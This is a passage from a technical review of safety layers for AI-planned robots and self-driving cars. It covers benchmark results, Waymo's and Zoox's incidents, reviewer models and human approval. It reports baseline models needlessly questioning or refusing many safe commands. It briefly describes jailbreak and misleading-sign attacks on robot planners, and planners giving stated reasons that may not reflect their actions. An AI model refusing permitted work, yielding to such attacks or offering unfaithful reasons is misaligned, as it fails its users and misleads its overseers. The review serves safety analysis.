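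This leaves each action unchecked while it runs. If the robot walks down a 10 m corridor at 0.5 m/s as a single action, 20 s pass between checks. The local controller may avoid a child who runs up halfway, but it has no information about hot drinks. The permanent halt could also cause trouble, because a robot that breaks a condition just after switching on a hob would not be allowed to switch it off.

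### Results on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's authorisation stages on 230 written commands. The reported percentages work out to 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands, one fewer than 230. They compared SafeGate with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check for broken constraints and cannot ask questions. All three ran on GPT-4o. The team also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in a single prompt and had each model approve the command, ask a question or refuse.

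| Method | Safe commands approved (of 83) | Safe commands questioned or refused | Unsafe commands approved (of 100) | Ambiguous commands questioned (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 4 questioned, 2 refused | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 40 questioned | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 66 questioned, 7 refused | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 12 refused | 26 | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 21 refused | 39 | cannot ask |

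SafeGate stopped all 100 unsafe commands, refusing 96 and asking about the other four. With a sample of 100, the true miss rate on similar commands could still be about 3%. The comparison with SELP is not quite fair, because SELP's designers assumed the commands would be safe and concentrated on planning.

GPT-4o alone is the most useful baseline because SafeGate uses the same model. It also stopped every unsafe command, so SafeGate's extra structure did not improve detection on this test. SafeGate did approve more of the safe commands, 77 compared with 43. However, it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous commands, for which the benchmark treats asking as the correct response. It approved or refused the other 33 without the missing information. A greater readiness to approve or refuse commands may explain both changes. Obi and colleagues call SafeGate's questions selective but accept that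 this part needs more work.

More than 40% of the test commands were unsafe, which also makes every method in the table look better than it would if unsafe commands were rare. Suppose a household gives 1,000 commands, one of them unsafe. At its measured rates, SafeGate would stop the unsafe command, but it would also question about 48 safe ones and refuse about 24. After answering dozens of needless questions, people might well stop reading them.

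Obi and colleagues also tested the systems on 30 simulated household scenes, some of which were dangerous only because of a combination of objects, or only after the robot had finished. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard approved 28. Every scene was hazardous, though, so a system that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate. The team also tried the contracts on a physical robot and describes the outcome, but gives no success rate. There is therefore much less evidence for checking between actions than for the initial authorisation.

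### Spoken rules that a fast filter enforces

A rule about meaning can also apply during a movement if software first turns it into distances and speeds. Feng, Zhang and Bansal built such a system for wheeled robots and described it in *From Words to Safety* (November 2025).

When someone says "move slowly near the bed", GPT-4o fills in a short form with the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning. It converts vague requests such as "be quiet around the bed" into the same kinds of limit, and asks the user to clarify requests that are too unclear. A vision system then finds the bed using two image models. The first recognises a wide range of named objects but outlines them roughly, so the system also uses a second model that draws accurate outlines without the right names. The software keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough ones,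 and uses a depth camera to place the object on the robot's map.

The filter calculates a margin l(x) for each state x, which is positive while the robot obeys the rule. For "keep 0.25 m away from cars", l is the distance to the nearest car minus 0.25 m. For a speed limit, it is the limit minus the current speed. The filter simulates 50 possible command sequences at a time and looks for the one whose worst moment is least bad:

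V = max over sequences of (min over steps k of l(xₖ))

If V stays above a threshold after the planner's command, the command goes through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the first command of the safest sequence it has found. This takes 2 ms on average, and a version that makes smaller, smoother corrections takes 10 ms. Both fit easily within the 50 ms control cycle. The filter can accept a new rule at any time, whereas engineers usually define the safe set for a control barrier function in advance. But the filter's guarantee is weaker, because it samples only some possible futures and predicts only a short way ahead.

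Feng and colleagues ran 22 rules or combinations of rules five times each in simulated homes, gardens and public rooms.

| Type of rule | Runs | Rule obeyed | Robot ran out of time | Rule obeyed with a collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of an area | 20 | 100% | 10% | 25% |
| Do not pass beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Keep a set distance | 10 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
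| Slow down near an object | 30 | 93% | 3% | 17% |
| Combined rules | 15 | 93% | 20% | 33% |
| Vague warnings, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 10 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The robot broke a rule in three of the 110 runs. It ran out of time in 14, either because the vision system had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the planner. The route planner also received the forbidden areas, so the results measure the whole system, not just the filter. The simulated sensors were perfect and the surroundings did not move.

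In a separate test of the language step, which covered only 12 instructions, GPT-4o produced the correct form in 52 of 60 attempts and a request for clarification in the other eight. The team also tried one rule on a physical robot, "Don't go under the standing desk". The robot went around the desk, but with only a collision filter it tried to take the shortcut underneath.

The language model runs only when someone states a rule, so it adds no delay to later movements. However, a rule spoken at the last moment may take effect too late.

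### A second language model as reviewer

People will not think to mention every hazard, so in some designs, such as SAFER, a second language model reviews the planner's output. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a detailed version for software agents. The reviewer receives each proposed action and its context, and chooses whether to execute the action, ask a person or refuse. It may not rewrite the action, which prevents it from introducing mistakes of its own. It should ask when a detail that matters for safety is missing, when someone claims to be passing on another person's permission, or when the effect would be serious and irreversible. The same criteria would suit robots, for example when one is about to pour away an unlabelled liquid.

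The single-prompt baselines in Obi and colleagues' test give some idea of how well a reviewer performs for robots. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash let no unsafe commands through, but they also held up 48% and 88% of the safe ones, respectively. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at telling safe commands from unsafe ones.

Google has the planner do some of the safety checking. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. In a separate video test, the model located key events with an average error of 0.96 s. If it detected a person that late, a robot walking at 1 m/s would travel almost another metre. A monitor that reads distance sensors directly should trigger the emergency stop, and the model's stop should supplement it.

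#### The delay a reviewer adds

A reviewer that takes 1 s per check adds 1 s to a ten-step plan if it reads the whole plan once, but 10 s if it checks every step separately. By the tenth step, however, the single review is based on old information. A sensible compromise is to review the whole plan once and check again only before steps that the robot cannot undo. The robot could also start on a harmless step, such as walking to the kitchen, during the review.

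For a moving car or drone, review time adds to the planner's latency. If the planner takes 2 s and the reviewer 1 s, a controller like AESOP's has to keep its fallbacks available for 3 s.

#### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose the planner misreads 5% of dangerous scenes and the reviewer misses 10% of the planner's errors (both numbers are invented). If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through in 0.5% of those scenes. But a reviewer that reads only the planner's description of the scene may miss nearly all of the planner's errors, which would keep the rate close to 5%. For example, if the description calls a knife a spoon, the reviewer may approve a plan that is safe as described but dangerous in the actual room.

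Bhamidipaty and colleagues found Claude models much safer in text than in control of a simulated robot, and conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate safety. A reviewer therefore needs its own view of the scene, ideally from a different sensor, in keeping with the independence rule in Synergistic Simplex.

Separate cameras will not help if both models fail to recognise the same danger. Suppose Fable had reviewed Astra's plans and objected only to the task that Fable itself had refused. As a rough estimate from the RoboHarm figures, it would have blocked all 17 of Astra's completed doll trials but none of the 43 other hazardous trials Astra completed. A model that only looks for danger might do better, but a reviewer's errors are not necessarily independent of the planner's just because the two models come from different companies.

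### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has built a series of tests for semantic hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions drawn from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the second version. Its designers used generative models to turn injury reports and lists of physical constraints into written scenarios, images and videos. In one type of question, the system being tested has to identify the most likely injury in a given scene.

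These questions test whether a model can recognise a danger, but not whether it will act on that knowledge during a task. In July 2026, Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing a model as a working planner. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on two related tests, one of following safety instructions and the other of detecting people nearby.

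Google released the newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, in November 2026 to measure resistance to hostile inputs. A person can word an instruction to get around a model's training, and a sign or label in the scene can mislead a planner that reads it. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for its general model Gemini 4 Argon. Huang, V B and colleagues group the defences against such inputs into formal rules that software enforces while the robot runs, oversight by additional language models, and more careful prompts.

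That is a strong result, but a single attempt still has about one chance in 200 of succeeding. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39%. Robot makers should therefore limit repeated attempts and keep force and speed limits outside the model's control. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly argues for combining semantic, physical and operational safeguards, since no single one is a perfect barrier.

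### Hazards nobody listed

A high score on a fixed test measures performance only on hazards like those in the test. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the commonsense constraints of human surroundings "innumerable", so any list will be incomplete. Injury reports are a good source of hazards because they record what has hurt people, and the ASIMOV team can add new reports as they appear. But the reports mostly describe accidents without robots, so they may teach a model little about hazards such as a humanoid running out of power in front of a fire exit. A hazard that only robots create would enter the reports only after it had injured someone.

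SafeGate's library has the same limit, so its designers added a rule that stops the task when a hazard matches no template. That rule works only if the language model detects the hazard. Obi and colleagues wrote both the original templates and the test commands, so the perfect score may partly reflect hazards the team already had in mind. A harder test would remove every template and example about one type of hazard, such as electricity, and measure how often the system still stopped tasks involving it. Outsiders could also write the test scenes without seeing the library.

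Even a thorough test can miss many rare errors. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes daily. Most of those might be harmless, such as a dropped towel. A benchmark can estimate how common the known kinds of mistake are, but it can't estimate the rate of a kind that is absent from its scenes.

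## Evidence from vehicles and robots in service

Fleets in daily use encounter hazards that benchmark designers did not anticipate, and some of these appear in crash statistics or recall notices. But these records describe whole machines, so it is hard to attribute a good or bad result to the planner, the local controller or the safety monitor. The amount of evidence also varies. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published an outline of its software and a detailed crash record. The evidence for NVIDIA's newest driving model is limited to test results so far, and the evidence for Figure's humanoids is mainly videos.

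### Waymo's VLM gives hints

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the software more fully. Two parts of the driving model process the scene. The first, a sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs the objects around the car, what they are, and a set of internal vectors. The second is a VLM that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. It uses camera images to interpret rare scenes that require general knowledge. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

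Waymo's VLM therefore only adds a signal to the information the decoder uses to work out a trajectory, and doesn't command a controller. By contrast, SayCan's planner picks a skill, and Chen and colleagues' cloud model issues a directive such as "left". Waymo illustrates its approach with an example similar to the burning landing pad, a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, but doesn't describe a real case. The lanes beside the vehicle may be clear, so the geometry gives no reason to stop, but the VLM can prompt the car to take another route or turn round.

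Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) reports that Waymo found vision-language models good at high-level reasoning but "too slow for real-time control" and weak at spatial judgment. Waymo therefore uses them for "hints", such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at the scene of a collision.

A hint is probably safer than a command when the VLM is late, because the decoder still has the fast encoder's output and can produce a trajectory without the hint. But neither post gives the VLM's latency, how often it runs, or how the decoder treats a hint based on an old image. These details would be useful because in Peng and colleagues' pavement tests, whether the VLM helped the robot or made it perform worse depended on how the system handled old advice.

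Waymo's large "teacher" models are too big to run on a vehicle, so Waymo uses them to train compact "student" models with the same general structure, and these run on the car. What a teacher model can recognise is therefore only a rough guide to what the car can recognise.

### A validator that is partly learned

Waymo says an independent, AI-based onboard system checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

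This layer is a safety monitor, but it differs from Simplex, in which engineers verify the reserve controller and calculate when it must take over. Waymo's limits may be fixed, but learned software helps to decide whether a trajectory breaks them, and nobody has a general way to bound such software's errors. However, a learned checker may be able to judge things that a braking-distance formula leaves out, such as whether the driver in the next lane is about to merge. The posts include no figures for how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often it does so wrongly, and they don't describe the fallback.

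The posts also leave unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the world decoder produces signals for trajectory validation, and safety checks during driving use the objects and road features that the main model identifies. If the validator relies on those outputs, it breaks the independence rule in Bansal and colleagues' proof and could miss the same things the encoder misses. Waymo may, however, have given the validator its own way of detecting obstacles.

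Even a fully independent validator might not help with the burning vehicle. A trajectory that passes close to the fire can obey every traffic law and avoid hitting any solid object. If the VLM sends no hint, or the decoder gives the hint too little weight, a check against physics and traffic law might not reject the trajectory.

### What the crash record shows

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety data hub compares their crash counts with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

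| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% fewer |

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) concluded from these figures that the taxis are much safer than human drivers. The data support that for ordinary city streets. The top row comes from only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 50, and chance is very unlikely to explain such a gap. Some single-city figures are much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

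The comparison depends on how Waymo adjusted the human crash rates. The company raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's taxis would still have had about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also weighted the human rates towards the districts where its taxis drive most, which is reasonable because crash risk varies within a city. It could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

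The benefit varies with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's taxis were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 340. They were in 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 139. The front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published counts don't show which vehicle ran into the other.

A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

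The results for San Francisco differ more. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Both can be right because the analyses cover different periods and severities, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes one counts. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

#### Why one layer can't take the credit

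The crash record reflects Waymo's whole operation, including the encoder, the VLM, the decoder, the validator, the detailed maps, the remote staff who assist the cars, and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. Waymo also retrains its models continually, so the 220 million miles cover many versions of the software.

The VLM's contribution to safety would be especially hard to measure because the VLM matters most in rare scenes. Suppose that once every 500,000 miles a taxi meets a hazard that only the VLM would recognise, and that one in 50 of these encounters would injure somebody if the VLM were switched off (both numbers are invented). Without the VLM, 220 million miles of driving would include about 440 such encounters and nine extra injury crashes. Waymo had about 156 injury crashes in total, and a count of that size can vary by 12 or more by chance. Waymo could therefore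 remove the VLM and see no clear change in its crash rate.

To measure one layer's contribution, Waymo would have to replay the same scenes in simulation with that layer on and off, or publish how often the VLM's hints changed a trajectory and how often the validator rejected a trajectory. The road data do set an upper limit on the harm from each layer, because the car as a whole, including any mistakes the VLM makes, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets in the comparison.

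Those streets exclude freeways, where Waymo has had trouble with a different hazard. Barmann (2026) reports in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026, after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which its cars failed to recognise active construction zones or closed ramps. A closed lane can be empty, flat and drivable, so the hazard is semantic, and having a VLM on board did not prevent the incidents. Barmann does not identify the cause, which could lie in the VLM, the decoder or the maps.

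### The robotaxi in the smoke

A robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, met a similar problem on 20 June 2026. Zoox reported it to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The report does not describe how Zoox's planning software works or indicate that it includes a language model, but the hazard is relevant here.

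The car, which had no passengers, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene nobody had yet marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote employee guided it as it reversed out, and firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries. The form describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. The field for the cause of the defect is blank.

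The location is also uncertain, as the recall report does not give one. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas, while Barmann suggested a fire in San Francisco on the same day.

Smoke is difficult for a monitor that works with positions and speeds, because a car can physically drive through it and a system that braked for every cloud of exhaust or steam would stop constantly. A human driver would take thick smoke across a road as a sign of fire, and of hoses and firefighters not yet visible. Cones make the same scene much easier for software because they mark an area to avoid, whatever the reason, but in this case they arrived after the car had left.

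A VLM might have recognised the smoke as a warning. Waymo's burning-vehicle example is similar, but the flames are visible in that case. Here the smoke hid the scene from the cameras, which the VLM also relies on, so the model would have had to infer the danger from the smoke alone, early enough for the car to stop before entering it.

The emergency stop shows why stopping is not always a safe fallback. The hard braking may have prevented a collision, but it left the car inside a fire scene, where it could block a fire engine or a hose, and the car needed a person to get it out. A better rule for such scenes would be to stop before entering, or to keep a route out, as AESOP does with its recovery regions.

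Zoox told the regulator about the event on 25 June, and its safety committee decided on 7 July to recall the software on all 105 vehicles that had used it since late April. In its first filing, of which NHTSA's copy is dated 8 July, Zoox promised a software update. By the time it updated the filing on 16 July, it had installed the new software on every affected car in use on public roads. In the meantime, it had strengthened its existing measures to keep the cars away from active fires. These measures work even if the car can't recognise smoke, but only for fires that someone has reported.

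Zoox's review found no other event of this kind in its fleet, but other companies have had comparable ones. According to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes or blocking the way.

Events like these may barely show up in crash statistics. The Zoox report mentions no collision, and a taxi that delays a fire engine by a minute doesn't raise its company's injury rate, even if someone dies in the fire. To measure how well a planner handles semantic hazards, regulators would need a separate count of wrongly entered scenes and blocked emergency vehicles, along with the miles driven. Calculating a rate from Zoox's single event would require the company's mileage.

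When a vehicle meets an unlisted hazard in service, its developers can at least add it to the list. Zoox wrote an update for handling smoke within a month of the fire. Waymo has automated part of the process with a model called the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor decisions. The company then generates better alternatives, retrains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation before release. This works for mistakes that the Critic flags or that a passenger or member of the public notices. If the Critic has the same blind spot as the driving model, nobody may review a dangerous moment in the logs.

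### Alpamayo 2 Edge: deciding when to reason

In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model that does both slow and fast reasoning on the car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes it as a VLA with 2 billion parameters. The model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and navigation instructions, and outputs a trajectory and, when needed, a written explanation for it. This is a new role for the Alpamayo family, because an earlier NVIDIA page described the family's models as cloud-based teachers for smaller models, not as software to run in a vehicle.

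On NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, the new model takes 160 to 190 ms from camera image to trajectory. A car at 30 m/s travels about 5 m in that time, compared with 60 m for a planner that takes 2 s. If the model runs continuously, the car follows each trajectory until the image it was based on is at most about 0.4 s old, in which time the car travels 11 m. The model can therefore replan several times a second, but the car still needs a local controller to follow the trajectory between updates.

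The model saves time in ordinary driving by leaving out the written explanation. *英伟达博客发声* (郑佳美, 2026) explains that when the model classifies a scene as routine, it outputs a short marker in place of the reasoning. It still processes the images and computes a trajectory. In a more complicated scene, it writes out which features of the traffic led to which action.

This is a kind of event-driven reasoning without a separate detector to trigger it. AESOP calls its language model when an independent score crosses a threshold that engineers can set and test. Alpamayo 2 Edge learned from examples when to write out its reasoning, and NVIDIA has not described any outside classifier that checks this choice. If the model misclassifies a fire hose as a crack in the road, it may also classify the scene as routine and output a wrong trajectory with no explanation for the driver or engineer to examine.

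NVIDIA's labelling software looked for moments when a recorded car changed its behaviour, for example by slowing down or turning, and asked a vision-language model to explain the change. This avoids millions of repetitive descriptions of cars driving straight ahead. But if a human driver failed to notice a hazard and drove on, the software would find no change to explain, and a model trained on these examples could learn that such a scene is routine.

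#### The tests so far

The trajectory has 64 points covering the next 6.4 s. In a test on 1,392 recorded samples, 郑佳美 reports an average error of 0.52 m over 5 s. The error is measured only on the best of six predicted trajectories, but a car on the road has to choose one without knowing which is best.

NVIDIA also trained the model by trial and error in a simulator, where each trajectory changes what the car encounters next. This improved its simulated driving by 48.9% over the best version without that training. In 875 simulated scenes, each run three times, the car averaged about 15 km per at-fault crash or departure from the road.

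This rate is not comparable with Waymo's record, though it would be terrible for a taxi service. It counts leaving the road as well as crashing, comes from simulated test scenes instead of ordinary trips, and measures how the model drives without the safety software that NVIDIA recommends running alongside it. The rate does show that developers should not let this model drive without such software.

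In December, NVIDIA (2026) also released a version of the model for humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles. It turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into waypoints, each with a position and a heading, for the robot's existing controller to follow. The published navigation results come from simulated buildings and a simulated quarry, so they don't yet show how this version behaves around people.

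### The conventional software beside it

NVIDIA's driving platform, DRIVE AV, has two software stacks. On its product page, NVIDIA describes one as conventional, safety-certified software that perceives the road and plans a route through it. The other is an "end-to-end" AI stack, which includes Alpamayo and learns to turn sensor data into driving. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with DRIVE AV, the AI stack does the core driving while the conventional stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails.

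In a third account, about its Halos operating system, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that engineers have designed and analysed to stay within defined bounds. They include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The operating system meets ASIL D, the strictest level of the main safety standard for car electronics, and isolates critical functions so that a fault elsewhere can't reach the vehicle's controls.

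This is closer to Simplex than Waymo's partly learned validator is, because engineers can work out in advance what a fixed braking rule will do for a given measurement. The operating system's certificate gives assurance that the software runs predictably, but not that Alpamayo has understood the scene. An emergency brake that responds to large solid objects would probably let the car drive over the fire hose.

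NVIDIA's descriptions leave out two details that would help in judging the design. The first is the rule for choosing between the stacks when they disagree, for instance when the AI stack plans to pass a stopped lorry and the conventional stack plans to wait behind it. The second is how much sensor processing the two stacks share.

The CLA will not provide clear evidence about the planner either. Its driving system is level 2, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. A low crash rate could be due to the AI stack, the guardrails or an attentive driver. Waymo argues that supervised driving can also hide problems, because people may step in before a problem develops. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is sound. NVIDIA's announcement of the car doesn't mention Alpamayo, and the Edge model came out later, so results from the first CLAs should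 not be credited to it without checking which software the cars used.

### Helix and Helix 02

Figure's Helix has one of the best-documented splits between slow and fast layers among humanoids, though nearly all the documentation comes from the company. The slow layer is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs 7 to 9 times a second and writes a vector to shared memory. A motion model with 80 million parameters reads the latest vector while sending commands at 200 Hz. Each model has its own processor on the robot, so neither waits for the other.

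Figure trained the two models together with a time offset between their inputs that matched the delay on the real robot. DASH later used a random offset for the same purpose. At 7 to 9 Hz, a new vector arrives every 110 to 140 ms, so the robot can adjust its general plan fairly quickly when the scene changes.

About a year later, Figure extended the design to the robot's whole body. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer at the bottom, System 0, which runs at 1,000 Hz and controls balance and contact. System 0 is a neural network with 10 million parameters, trained in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

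Figure's replacement of 109,504 lines of code with a neural network, System 0, matters for safety because designers usually put the most predictable software at the lowest level of control. Few people could check all of that code, but engineers can find and test the line that limits a joint's speed. In a network, such a limit has no single location. Figure states that System 0 makes every motion smooth, safe and stable, but gives no measurements of falls or contact forces to support this. Its account also doesn't mention a separate safety filter. The robot may have one, for instance in the motor electronics, and it needs such a filter more now that its lowest-level controller is learned.

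#### What the dishwasher film can show

The main evidence for Helix 02 is a film in which the robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, and reloads and starts the machine. The robot performs 61 actions in four minutes without human help, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The film is good evidence that one learned system can walk and handle objects at the same time over a long task.

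Figure's dishwasher film is poor evidence of reliability, because it shows only one success. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rates and did not state how many attempts the film took. If each of the 61 actions succeeded 95% of the time, independently and with no chance to recover, about one run in 23 would be perfect. At 99%, more than half would be. A company could make the same film with either robot, so the film does not show whether the robot is reliable enough to be useful in a kitchen.

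The layer rates don't show whether the robot worked safely. System 0 issued about 240,000 commands during the four minutes, which shows that the robot could correct its balance quickly, but the count would be the same if the robot had caused an injury. The hours on Figure's pages are amounts of training data, not records of safe work. The first Helix was trained on 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely, and System 0 on 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

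Hours of real work would be more informative if the company also counted what went wrong. If a robot worked for 1,000 hours without injuring anyone, its true injury rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, and it would be hard to show that the rate was lower if the robot worked behind a fence. A useful record would list falls, unplanned contacts and human interventions per hour, and how much of the time people were within the robot's reach.

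## Human supervision and the rules for approval

The earlier a person acts, the more they can do to prevent an accident. A fleet manager can spend a week deciding where a robot may go, but a passenger who sees a lorry pull out has a second or two to react.

| What the person does | Time available | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets limits beforehand, such as a top speed or a forbidden area | Hours or days | What the safety monitor and local controller allow | Covers only what somebody foresaw |
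| Approves a plan | Seconds to minutes | Whether the machine starts on the plan | The scene can change while the person is reading |
| Advises the machine remotely | Seconds to minutes | The planner's next choice | Needs a connection and a free member of staff |
| Presses a stop | A second or two | The motion itself | The person has to notice the danger, and stopping may be unsafe |

Limits add no delay while the machine is moving, because software enforces them without waiting for human approval. A stop button connected to the local controller also acts quickly once somebody presses it. But if the person takes 1.5 s to notice the danger and react, a car at 30 m/s travels 45 m before the brakes come on, and braking at 5 m/s² takes another 90 m. A stop button therefore can't replace a collision filter on a fast vehicle. It is more useful on a delivery robot moving at 0.5 m/s, which covers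 only 0.75 m in the same 1.5 s.

With remote advice, a person answers a question or suggests a route while the vehicle's own software still does the driving. The vehicle needs something safe to do until the answer arrives, just as it does when waiting for a slow planner.

### Approving every plan or only some of them

Having a person approve plans usually adds much more latency than having a second language model do so. If the planner takes 2 s and the person 20 s, a car at 30 m/s travels 660 m before it acts on the plan. A household robot can wait that long once, but probably not before every step.

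People may have the least time to review the plans that most need it. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt describe this problem in factories, where a breakdown requires a decision within seconds that can affect later orders for hours. It usually makes more sense for a person to approve the destination, the permitted area and any irreversible steps before the machine sets off, and let local software make adjustments within those limits.

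The alternative is to ask a person only about plans that a monitor has flagged. This removes most of the delay, but a dangerous plan that the monitor doesn't flag never reaches the person. If the monitor flags 80% of dangerous plans and the person rejects 90% of those (both numbers are invented), together they stop 72%. Even a perfect reviewer could raise this only to 80%. A company could find out what the monitor misses by having staff review a random sample of unflagged plans afterwards, which would not delay any machine.

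Approving only flagged plans also requires that staff can keep up with the flags. They may manage this for one vehicle on an ordinary day but fall behind when something affects the whole fleet at once.

### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

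Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that a power outage caused a backlog of requests for human help. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that the car should go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the spike in requests left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

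Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its account doesn't give the number of requests, the size of the remote staff or the longest wait, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how such a system can fail. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each sends one request every two hours, for a total of 400 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 s to answer, five staff can answer 600 an hour and are free a third of the time.

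If the traffic lights fail and each of the 800 cars sends a question every 25 minutes, the staff receive 32 questions a minute and can answer 10. After ten minutes, about 180 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait about 18 minutes. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue eventually levels off, with 550 cars standing still.

The system in this example fails because one event causes all the cars to send questions at once, while the company chose its staffing for questions that arrive independently. This happens even though each car behaves cautiously and each member of staff works at normal speed. Stopping to wait is a reasonable fallback for one taxi, but it can block a city when hundreds of taxis do it together.

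The order in which staff answer the cars matters too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer questions for staff, but crossings they used to confirm now depend more on the car's software. An operator could keep a person involved by asking them for one decision covering the whole area, such as allowing every car there to treat dark lights as four-way stops. Cars could then send individual questions only about unusual junctions, such as one where a police officer is directing traffic. A fleet also needs a limit on the number of waiting cars, above which it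 stops accepting trips and parks the cars before they block the streets.

### Do a planner's written reasons explain its motion?

A person who approves a plan may rely on the planner's stated reason for it. Many driving VLAs write a sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" and then output a trajectory. The sentence could mislead a reviewer if the car does something else, or if it slows down for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian.

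*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the model's driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. To test for faithfulness, researchers have to change the reason or the scene and see whether the trajectory changes accordingly.

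#### Does the car do what the text describes?

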